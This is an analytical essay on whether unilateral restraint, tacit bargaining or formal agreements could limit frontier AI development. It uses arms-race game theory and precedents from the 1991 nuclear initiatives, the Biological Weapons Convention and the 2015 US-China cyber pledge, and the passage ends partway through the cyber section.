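# Unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal agreements as ways to restrain frontier AI development

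## The three strategies and when each can work

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies do most of it, the leading ones in the United States and China, and both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Many researchers, including some who run those companies, believe that such systems could do great harm and that competition leaves too little time to make them safe. But any developer can argue that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead. States faced the same problem with battleships and nuclear missiles, and political scientists who study arms races have terms for the ways out of it.

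*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three strategies a state can use to reduce arms competition with a rival: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. Its cases come from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. A list in the notes runs from France against England in 1840–1866 to the United States against the Soviet Union after 1946. Because the cases exclude races that ended in war, they are better evidence of how a strategy can work than of how often it fails.

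Unilateral restraint is holding back without requiring that a rival do the same. For instance, a state might buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, whatever its rival buys. Kenneth Oye explains in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that this can calm a rivalry because the state gives up some of what it could gain by a surprise attack, so its adversary has less to fear. But a state that limits its own power to exploit others often becomes easier to exploit, and its rival may not build fewer weapons. In an example from Downs and colleagues, one side's new defences make each of the other side's weapons 10% less effective. The other side must then buy about 10% more weapons, and spend about 10% more, to get the same military effect. If the higher cost leads it to settle for 5% less effect, it ends up with about 4.5% more weapons than before. If it settles for 15% less, it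 ends up with about 6.5% fewer.

Tacit bargaining is an attempt to change a rival's choices through one's own actions, when success depends on the rival's voluntary cooperation. This definition follows *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, which builds on a 1985 article, and uses "voluntary" to exclude coercion. An army that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that the enemy will too is bargaining tacitly, as is a government that answers a trade barrier with a tariff. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half, alongside a plan to build 400 small single-warhead missiles. Half the submarines would cruise in the Antarctic, half the Minuteman missile silos would be buried under 20 metres of earth, and half the bombers would be mothballed. Washington would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks,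 and make the arrangement permanent if it did. The deadline makes this a bargain. If Garwin had wanted the cut to stand whatever the Soviet Union did, it would have been unilateral restraint.

A formal agreement consists of negotiated, written commitments, whether legally binding or not. For example, at the London Conference of 1830–31 the European powers agreed that Belgium would be neutral, which closed a convenient invasion route into France. In a letter quoted by Downs and colleagues, the British foreign minister, Palmerston, argued that France had gained a great deal "by one stroke of the pen", since the Belgian fortresses were no longer points of attack against it.

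In practice the strategies overlap, because governments act and negotiate at the same time. Downs and colleagues name four sources of uncertainty that complicate the strategies. *Strategic misrepresentation* is deliberate deception about one's aims or forces, as when a government that intends to race says it would gladly stop. *Imperfect intelligence* is failure to see what a rival is doing, such as breaching an arms control agreement. *Problems of interpretation* arise when both sides see the same act but disagree about what it was. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on basic principles for détente but, as Oye notes, held markedly different views of what would violate them. *Problems of control* arise within each government. A leader may decide to reciprocate a rival's arms cut, for example, but find that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling the weapon.

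According to Oye, Downs and colleagues argue that whether a strategy works depends mainly on whether each side can recognise what the other does and control its own response, and on how each side ranks the possible outcomes.

### What each side wants

The only formal requirement for an arms race in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* is that each side prefers racing against a racing rival to holding back alone. Many kinds of preferences meet this requirement, but those in Chicken do not, because each of two drivers heading for a collision would rather swerve alone than crash. Downs and colleagues set Chicken aside as too unstable to describe years of steady arming. They use the name of a game to describe one side's preferences, since its rival may rank the outcomes quite differently. The numbers in the tables below are payoffs to the side that picks the row.

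In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if they had kept silent.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
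| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

Racing gives each side a higher payoff whether its rival races or holds back. Unilateral restraint against a racing rival has a payoff of 0, and an unenforced promise does not help because it does not change the payoffs. If the two sides meet only once, both will race.

Rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can make their future restraint depend on what the other side does now. Tacit bargainers can do this through Tit-for-Tat, a policy of copying the rival's last move. Downs and colleagues used a simulation to test how much error that policy tolerates. A formal agreement can set the conditions for restraint more precisely. According to Oye, negotiation adds a written definition of a violation, which leaves less room for dispute, surveillance provisions, which make violations easier to see, and publicity, which makes breaking one's word more damaging. Negotiators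 can also divide a large reduction into small steps, so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating on the next one.

In a Stag Hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but will race if it expects the other to race. In the original story, hunters surround a stag, and all of them eat well if everyone stays in place. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry.

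| Stag Hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

When neither side gains by cheating a rival who restrains, the obstacle to restraint is fear, which even a rival's purely defensive steps can cause. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, explained that policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. Two states that want only safety can therefore arm against each other. The dilemma is milder where each can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

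All three strategies can help in a Stag Hunt, because each side needs reassurance. A unilateral cut can provide it if the cut sacrifices more than a state determined to race would accept. A tacit exchange of small cuts builds a record of reliability. A treaty can provide reassurance through verification, which lets each party check that the others comply.

A side has Deadlock preferences if it would rather have both race than both hold back.

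| Deadlock | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 3 |

If even one party prefers racing to mutual restraint, no limit can benefit both sides. Oye writes that conflict is inevitable if both superpowers prefer racing to arms control. Gestures and treaty drafts will not move a government that prefers to race, though it may welcome talks as a way to slow the other side down. The remaining option is to change its preferences. Oye mentions that in SALT I, the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, American negotiators tried to teach their counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. It holds that both sides are safer if neither can escape retaliation.

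In the opposite case, which Oye calls Harmony, a side does better by holding back no matter what its rival does. A believer in free trade opens his country's markets even if other countries close theirs. A state may likewise give up a weapon because it never had much use for it, but this is weak evidence that unilateral restraint works between rivals who both want the weapon. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect Deadlock when we see conflict, before asking why the parties missed a deal, and to suspect Harmony when we see cooperation, before crediting anyone with resisting temptation.

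Preferences can also change. Oye points to Jervis's argument that a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into a Stag Hunt if the gains from mutual restraint rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side. In the first table, that would happen if the payoff for racing alone fell from 5 to below 3. New technology or new beliefs about what the technology does can shift payoffs in this way.

### How sure a side must be of its rival

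Take the Stag Hunt payoffs as given: 4 if both restrain, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race, and 0 for restraining alone. Let *p* be the chance, in one side's judgement, that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are then:

- restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint makes sense only if its expected payoff, 4*p*, is at least the 2 + *p* expected from racing, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. This requires *p* to be at least 2/3. At even odds, a side expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races even though it would most prefer that neither side did. The rival makes the same calculation and will also race if it expects this side to.

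Misrepresentation can prevent mutual restraint. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival has Deadlock preferences and is hiding them. Such a rival never restrains itself, so *p*, the probability that the rival restrains itself, cannot exceed 0.6. A side that sincerely wants mutual restraint will therefore race, even if it is certain that a well-meaning rival would hold back.

A strategy can raise *p* or lower the threshold that *p* must reach. If a side that restrains alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it can catch up quickly or defend itself well, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if racing alone is worth only 2. This agrees with Jervis's finding from the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperation is more likely when exploitation does the victim little harm and gains the exploiter little. A developer or government deciding whether to hold back may therefore benefit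 as much from preparing for a rival that races as from trying to work out the rival's intentions.

### How soon a violation must come to light

For cooperation to last in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the fear of losing future cooperation has to outweigh the temptation to cheat. Suppose each side gets a payoff of 5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. If a period is a month, a side with *d* = 0.9 values next month's gains at nine tenths of this month's. Suppose also that a violation goes unpunished for *k* periods, after which the other side stops cooperating for good.

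A side that complies forever receives 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A violator receives 5 for *k* periods and 1 in every period after that, worth [5(1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>) + *d*<sup>*k*</sup>]/(1 − *d*). Compliance pays if

3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*<sup>*k*</sup>, that is, if *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/2.

| Periods before punishment (*k*) | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
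| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The inequality means that, on the day of the violation, the violator must still value the payoffs that follow punishment at least half as much as the same payoffs today. Even rather impatient rivals can cooperate if detection is quick, but only patient ones will if cheating can go on for six periods. Downs and colleagues make the related point that if a side can respond to its rival's move within a week, the rivalry should be modelled as a game repeated weekly. The delay in the example includes the time a government needs to find a violation, agree on what it found and get its own bureaucracy to respond.

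The condition is stricter if racing alone is worth 9 instead of 5. *d*<sup>*k*</sup> must then reach 3/4, and for *k* = 6 the threshold rises from 0.89 to 0.95. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the game stays the same after a violation. Oye considers this a demanding assumption and gives surprise attack as a case where it fails, because the attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. It may also fail for breakout, which is leaving or secretly violating a limit to gain a lead before others can respond. The table is a fair guide if the lead soon fades, but if the lead is decisive, patience does not help because there is no later round in which to punish the violator.

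Restraint is also harder to enforce when there are more parties. Two rivals can aim punishment at each other, but Oye argues that in a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players, a threat to answer one defection with another falls on everyone, including those who cooperated, and may set off general defection. An AI developer that resumes racing because one competitor cheated likewise punishes its other competitors. Institutions can help by establishing an agreed definition of a violation and punishing only the violator. Companies under one government have an advantage over states such as the United States and China, because a legislature can impose rules on all the companies and a court can enforce them, while no such authority exists above the two states.

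### What is different about frontier AI

A trained AI model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, a process called inference. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates it at six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

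Training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a 100-day training run needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips draw about 40 megawatts, enough to power a small town. At two bytes each, the finished weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

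An inspector could hardly miss the 29,000 chips, which come from specialised factories, sit in large buildings and need a power supply that somebody has to connect. The drive holding the model would be much easier to miss, and a developer that deletes a model cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere. Garwin's 20 metres of earth over a missile silo, by contrast, would have been visible from above and slow to dig out. Arms controllers have usually counted weapons, but with AI they would have to count the chips used to produce the models.

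Release is also hard to undo. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can end access by closing the service. Once the company or a thief publishes the weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall them. Garwin's submarines could have sailed home after six weeks if Moscow had not responded, but a developer that publishes weights as a gesture of openness, or to match a rival, cannot withdraw them when the rival's behaviour changes.

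Developers can reproduce part of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the closed model's outputs. They need access only to those outputs. Ideas also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, and sometimes the news that a method works is enough to make others look for it.

Copying could make restraint easier or harder. It shrinks the reward for racing alone, because the lead does not last. It may also reduce the penalty for restraining alone, because a leader that slows down gives followers less to copy and can itself copy anyone who overtakes it. In the Stag Hunt example, both changes lower the level of trust needed for restraint. How much they matter between the United States and China depends on how fast Chinese developers copy, which is an empirical question. But copying also gives more parties the same capabilities, and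 some of them will have no interest in any bargain the leaders strike.

AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same model can have civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Many technologies are dual-use, and arms control scholars have theories about which of them states can still limit. AI is a difficult case because its uses look so alike from outside. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them, and a data centre gives little outward sign of which it is being used for. This makes the security dilemma as severe as it can be, because a government that sees a rival's data centre grow cannot tell whether it is for commerce or for preparing an attack.

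Restraint can apply to training, release or use, and it matters a good deal which of these a developer or government offers to limit.

*Restraint on training* prevents, or at least delays, new capabilities. A developer might decline to start a run or accept a ceiling on training compute. It might also practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities rather than stopping it or only delaying release. Training depends on chips and electricity, which outsiders can measure. These measurements put an upper limit on what a site could do but do not show what it is doing, because the same chips also run finished models for customers. And as methods improve, a given amount of compute produces more capability, so the same ceiling may allow a much stronger model later.

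*Restraint on release* means that a developer builds a model but withholds it, or its weights, from outsiders. Rivals can easily see whether a product is on sale, but not whether the developer is using the unreleased model in its own research. If it is, the race continues in private, and the developer has given up revenue rather than capability. The public is still safer from misuse, provided that nobody steals the weights.

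*Restraint on use* is the easiest to promise and the hardest to check. A company can refuse certain requests, and a state can rule out certain military applications, while keeping both the model and the computers. Either can reverse the decision within minutes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. In the repeated game above, *k* for this kind of violation has no obvious upper limit, because a state could use a forbidden application for years before anyone outside noticed, even if inspectors counted every chip in the country.

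## Two precedents: the nuclear cuts of 1991 and the ban on biological weapons

Arms controllers could not count everything during the Cold War either. In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to give up thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without signing anything or letting the other side check. Twenty years earlier they had negotiated a ban on biological weapons, also without inspections. The Soviet leadership approved a secret expansion of its biological weapons programme a few months before signing. In both cases an American president had acted first. Nuclear weapons are easier for outsiders to see than biological ones, because a warhead needs a missile, ship or aircraft to carry it and a guarded site to store it, while a biological weapon can be made in a building that also makes vaccines.

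### The announcements of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles. No treaty limited them in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its tactical weapons without waiting for a treaty, because he thought negotiations would be slow and unnecessary. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, replied eight days later with pledges of his own. Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, added to Gorbachev's pledges in January 1992. The three statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

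The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) lists most of the pledges, and Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, add the cut in American bombs:

| Weapons | Bush | Gorbachev | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched | Bring home and destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery munitions, tactical missile warheads and mines | Repeats Gorbachev's pledge |
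| On ships and attack submarines | Remove all in "normal circumstances"; destroy some, store the rest | Remove all and store them centrally | Destroy a third |
| On aircraft | Cut the stockpile of bombs by about two-thirds | Store the weapons of land-based naval aircraft | Halve the stockpile |
| On air defence missiles | No pledge | Store the warheads apart from the missiles and destroy a portion | Destroy half |

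The pledges also covered long-range forces. Corin records in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that both sides took strategic bombers off alert, and that Gorbachev did the same with 503 intercontinental missiles and stopped nuclear tests for a year.

Bush's cuts did not depend on a Soviet reply, so in that sense they were unilateral restraint. But he also named the steps he wanted Moscow to take, and he needed Moscow's cooperation for one of his aims, getting Soviet warheads under firm control. To that extent he was bargaining tacitly. Bush set no deadline and did not threaten to reverse the cuts, whereas Garwin's proposal had a six-week deadline.

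According to Sokov and Potter, Gorbachev's reply also included an often overlooked offer to negotiate a legally binding and verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons. The United States was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

### How far the cuts went

The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1991, by the Arms Control Association's count. It completed the withdrawals in 1992. Destroying the weapons took until 2003, five years past the original deadline, partly because the country could dismantle only a limited number of warheads a year. The destroyed weapons included about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles.

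The urgent task on the Soviet side was to bring warheads back to Russia. On 21 December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return every tactical warhead on their territory by 1 July 1992. The Soviet Union ceased to exist four days later, but all three met the deadline, about nine months after Bush's speech. By comparison, negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, had taken nine years.

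The number of warheads the initiatives removed is much less certain. Corin gives a figure of perhaps 17,000 withdrawn from service, while Sokov and Potter give a reduction of at least 25,000. Much of the gap probably comes from differing estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991, which range from 12,000 to about 22,000. Since 2004 Russian officials have said that they cut that arsenal by 75%, which would leave 3,000 warheads on the lowest estimate and about 5,500 on the highest. American figures contain discrepancies too. Corin reports that the United States pledged to eliminate its entire stock of 850 Lance missile warheads but had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

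Nobody verified the cuts, and the initiatives included no inspections or exchange of data. In 1997 Russia and NATO began to tell each other the percentages by which they had cut, but they stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999. The two sides also meant different things by "central storage". Sokov and Potter explain that the Americans understood it as a place far from the missile and naval bases, while the Russians took it to mean any site run by the Defence Ministry department that guards nuclear weapons. Some of those sites are at naval bases, so a warhead could be in "central storage" near the submarine that used to carry it. This is the problem of interpretation that Downs and colleagues describe, and negotiating a text would at least have forced the parties to define the term.

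Figures for long-range weapons suggest what a treaty with verification can add. In September 2022, when Russia last supplied data under the New START treaty, it had 1,549 deployed warheads assigned to 540 launchers, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). For several years, the American government estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nearly every Russian launcher for tactical nuclear weapons can also carry conventional ones, so counting launchers reveals little about the number of warheads.

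### Why announcing first worked

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. During the coup American intelligence services noticed what Corin calls "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, and officials in Washington were unsure who controlled the arsenal. Tactical warheads worried them most because they were the most vulnerable to theft. In early September Bush told his advisers to prepare proposals, and he announced them three weeks later.

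Soviet leaders had the same fear. Sokov and Potter write that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist movement with an armed wing, had already tried to seize nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet military had begun pulling warheads out of most of the republics before Bush spoke. Gorbachev also needed to save money, and he hoped that good relations with Bush would help him at home. On the most pressing matter, the two governments' preferences were close to Harmony, because each wanted Soviet warheads back in Russia whatever the other did.

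The United States also gave up little by moving first. A study for Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had found that nuclear artillery shells were expensive and trouble-prone, and that accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Germany and South Korea were increasingly uneasy about hosting American warheads. The Joint Chiefs had even proposed eliminating all nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping a good part of the warheads in storage.

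Sceptics therefore argue that the cuts would have come anyway. Corin cites Alexei Arbatov, a Russian parliamentarian, who said in 1999 that the warheads Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up were due to become obsolete. This seems plausible for many of the warheads, but the timing mattered, because a warhead that Russia would have scrapped in 1999 could have gone missing in Ukraine in 1992. The initiatives also gave Gorbachev political cover to move quickly.

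Later attempts to repeat the method fared worse. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed cutting long-range arsenals by two-thirds without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives. Vladimir Putin agreed to the cut but wanted a binding treaty, and the result was the very short Moscow Treaty of 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama, hoping to avoid a Senate vote, suggested a joint declaration lowering the New START limit by about a third, to 1,000 warheads. Russia had no fear like that of 1991 pushing it to agree, and it refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

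### What became of the pledges

In October 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered the initiatives binding, and a Foreign Ministry official called them a "goodwill" gesture. Yet Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely completed the promised cuts two or three years later. In 2018 the ministry announced, for no obvious reason, that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". Russia's statements about its pledges have therefore been a poor guide to what it was doing with its warheads.

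The United States has begun to reverse one part of the 1991 cuts. The Navy took its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles off ships and submarines by mid-1992 and retired them by 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a successor, partly in answer to a new Russian missile. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and then ordered the Pentagon to field it. Kadlec (2026), staff director of the council that coordinates American nuclear weapons programmes, testified in April that the government was proceeding with the missile. Funding is less certain, as ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reported a month later that the 2027 budget request left the missile out.

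Supporters of the new missile say that Russia never kept its pledges. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which favours the programme, argues that Russia was supposed to eliminate its ship-based tactical weapons and did not, citing the nuclear-capable cruise missiles on Russian warships today. But the pledges of 1991 and 1992 required Russia to take all warheads off its ships and destroy only a third of those warheads, and a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead usually carries a conventional one. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia fits warheads to its tactical launchers in normal circumstances. They estimate, with low confidence, that it has about 1,794 tactical warheads. They also find that a nuclear storage site in Belarus is nearly complete. If Russia moves warheads there, it will undo part of the consolidation of 1992.

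Even so, Russia's tactical arsenal has stayed at a small fraction of its 1991 size for two decades without a treaty requiring it. The destruction of warheads probably explains this more than the promise does, since a government that changes its mind has to pay to build them again. The remaining imbalance has become a grievance. In February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

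### The renunciation of 1969 and the Convention of 1972

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, which spread living microbes to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American programme that included a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced, without conditions, that the United States would never use such weapons, would destroy its stocks and would do only defensive research. A six-month review by his National Security Council had concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

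*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests less obvious motives for Nixon's renunciation. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and planners feared that hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If the United States gave them up as useless, others might conclude that they were not worth the effort. Nixon also faced heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. If the reviewer is right, the United States was sincere in giving up the weapons but misleading in presenting them as useless, and a government that had run its own trials had reason to doubt that claim.

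Britain's draft treaty would have banned research and allowed on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or possessing microbes and toxins of types or in quantities that peaceful purposes, such as protection against disease, do not justify. A party that suspects a violation may complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

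At the end of 1971, when the Convention was nearly ready to sign, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme. The programme violated the Convention from the day it took effect. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when a leading Soviet scientist defected to Britain. Even then, the Kremlin rebuffed British and American protests while its leaders debated the cover-up, according to internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

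In the previous section's repeated game, with one period per year, cooperation can survive a detection delay of 14 years (1975 to 1989) only if each side's discount factor is at least 0.95. The game also assumes that detection leads to punishment, but the obvious punishment, an American return to biological weapons, was never likely, because the United States had given them up for reasons that did not depend on Soviet behaviour.

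### Whether Moscow believed the renunciation

The fullest history of the Soviet programme, a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes "a horrendous mistake by the United States", according to a summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Starting in the late 1960s, American intelligence fed Moscow false reports that the United States had a clandestine biological weapons programme. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. The Soviet leadership was therefore receiving these reports while Nixon was telling the world that the United States had stopped.

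The deception may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the book quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). On this reading, the Soviet Union had something like Stag Hunt preferences. It raced because it expected the United States to race, and inspections at Fort Detrick might have changed its mind.

There are reasons to doubt this. The summary says only that the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Soviet statements about American weapons are almost worthless as evidence of what those officials believed. Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes a Soviet campaign, from 1949 into the final decade or so of the Cold War, that accused the United States of using biological weapons all over the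 world. All the accusations were fabricated. CISSM's account also gives a small group of scientists much of the responsibility for keeping the programme going. Their budgets depended on an American threat, so they had good reason to accept reports of one.

The dispute is hard to settle because Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified records. Interviews can establish what the laboratories did, but most of those scientists were not present when the leadership decided. The evidence still suggests that fear was not the only motive. The programme outlasted the deception by many years, and a leadership worried mainly about American cheating could have asked to restore the inspections proposed in the British draft.

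### Why medical laboratories could serve a weapons programme

To develop a vaccine, researchers have to grow the microbe, learn what makes it dangerous, infect animals and see whether the vaccine protects them. Weapons researchers do much the same work for a different purpose. Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives that both countries' early programmes bred microbes for virulence and hardiness. Scientists also tried to make strains that resisted antibiotics, so that treatment would fail, and strains with altered surface antigens, the molecules by which the immune system recognises a microbe. A strain with new antigens may infect people vaccinated against the old one. But a doctor studying drug resistance or preparing a vaccine against a future strain also has good reason to keep such microbes.

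The Soviet Union built its programme around this overlap. Biopreparat was ostensibly a civilian organisation, but according to CISSM its real task was to manage a top-secret programme code-named Ferment. Ferment used genetic engineering to develop disease agents that had never existed in nature. Satellite photographs of its buildings could not show what was growing inside them.

Stocks are also a poor thing to count. With enough food and space, a bacterium that divides every half hour has about a trillion descendants after 20 hours. A country can therefore destroy every weapon it owns, keep a vial in a freezer for vaccine research, and rebuild its stock later. It takes longer to learn how to dry the microbes, keep them alive and spread them in particles small enough to inhale, but the staff keep that knowledge after the weapons are destroyed.

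### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991, as the first details of the Soviet programme reached Western governments, the parties to the Convention asked a group of experts to study how states might verify compliance. In 1994 the parties set up a body to negotiate a binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required each state to declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another party accused it of a violation.

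In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the text and that no amount of redrafting would fix it. The administration of George W. Bush held that inspectors would probably fail to find a hidden programme, while their visits could expose American defensive research and the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. Negotiators also disagreed over export controls on biological equipment, which some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen and Western governments refused to relax. But the American decision ended the effort. In December the United States proposed closing down the negotiating body, and the conference reviewing the Convention adjourned for a year without agreement.

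Supporters of the protocol replied that inspectors did not have to catch every cheat. A state with a secret programme would have had to file false declarations, keep its records consistent with them and train its staff to lie to visitors, and each of these tasks would have created another chance of a mistake or a defector. This argument is reasonable, and the defection of 1989 supports it. But the United States had raised a real difficulty. To tell a weapons strain from a vaccine strain, an inspector needs to see the strain, the notebooks and the production process, which a drug company wants to keep from its competitors.

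### Acting first, matching and signing

Both presidents gave up weapons that their own advisers considered of little use. That made it easy to go first, but it also made their decisions weak evidence of whether the United States would give up weapons it valued. Bush got a response within eight days because he asked for specific steps from a government that already wanted to take most of them. Nixon asked for nothing and may have made the Convention easier to conclude, but there is no sign that he slowed the Soviet programme. Going first seems to have worked when the other side had its own reasons to follow.

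The reciprocal nuclear cuts of 1991 were made quickly and without a treaty, and they survived vague terms and missing numbers partly because small violations mattered little. If Russia secretly kept a thousand more nuclear artillery shells than it had promised, the United States still had thousands of long-range warheads to deter it. A hidden biological weapons programme, in contrast, was the very danger the Convention was meant to prevent. Rivals can do without verification when an undetected violation would leave them roughly as safe as before. Artillery shells meet that condition much more easily than an anthrax plant or a secret training run that could give one side a decisive lead.

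Unlike the initiatives, the Convention defined what counted as a violation. The Soviet Union therefore had to hide its programme and lie about it for years, and Britain and the United States had a rule to cite when they protested. When Russia wanted to distance itself from the initiatives in 2004, it called them goodwill gestures. But the Convention did nothing to reveal violations, and a government that trusted the Soviet signature would have thought itself safer than it was.

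The lack of verification was also partly an American choice. American negotiators helped remove inspections from the British draft, George H. W. Bush's administration passed up Gorbachev's offer of a verifiable treaty in 1991, and George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol in 2001. AI developers would face the same choice about their own laboratories, because checking how they use their chips and models could mean letting a rival's inspectors see their most valuable secrets.

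## Earlier limits on software: hacking pledges and export controls

Governments have tried to restrict the sale and use of hacking software, although it is even easier to hide than a vial of anthrax and the engineers who defend networks need similar programs. In 2013 some 40 countries agreed to require export licences for certain hacking tools, and in 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by computer. These are the closest precedents for limits on AI models, because hacking tools, like model weights, cost almost nothing to copy and are useful to both attackers and defenders.

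### The pledge of September 2015

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company that later became part of FireEye, published evidence that a Chinese army unit had been stealing companies' secrets for years. President Barack Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi Jinping that June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking weakened his case, as FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts. His administration then turned to penalties:

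- **May 2014:** The Justice Department charges five Chinese army officers, its first charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking.
- **August 2014:** It charges a Chinese businessman with organising thefts from American defence companies.
- **April 2015:** Obama authorises sanctions on people who hack American companies for their trade secrets.
- **August and September 2015:** Newspapers report that the administration is preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

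On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). Nine days later he and Xi announced their pledge that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

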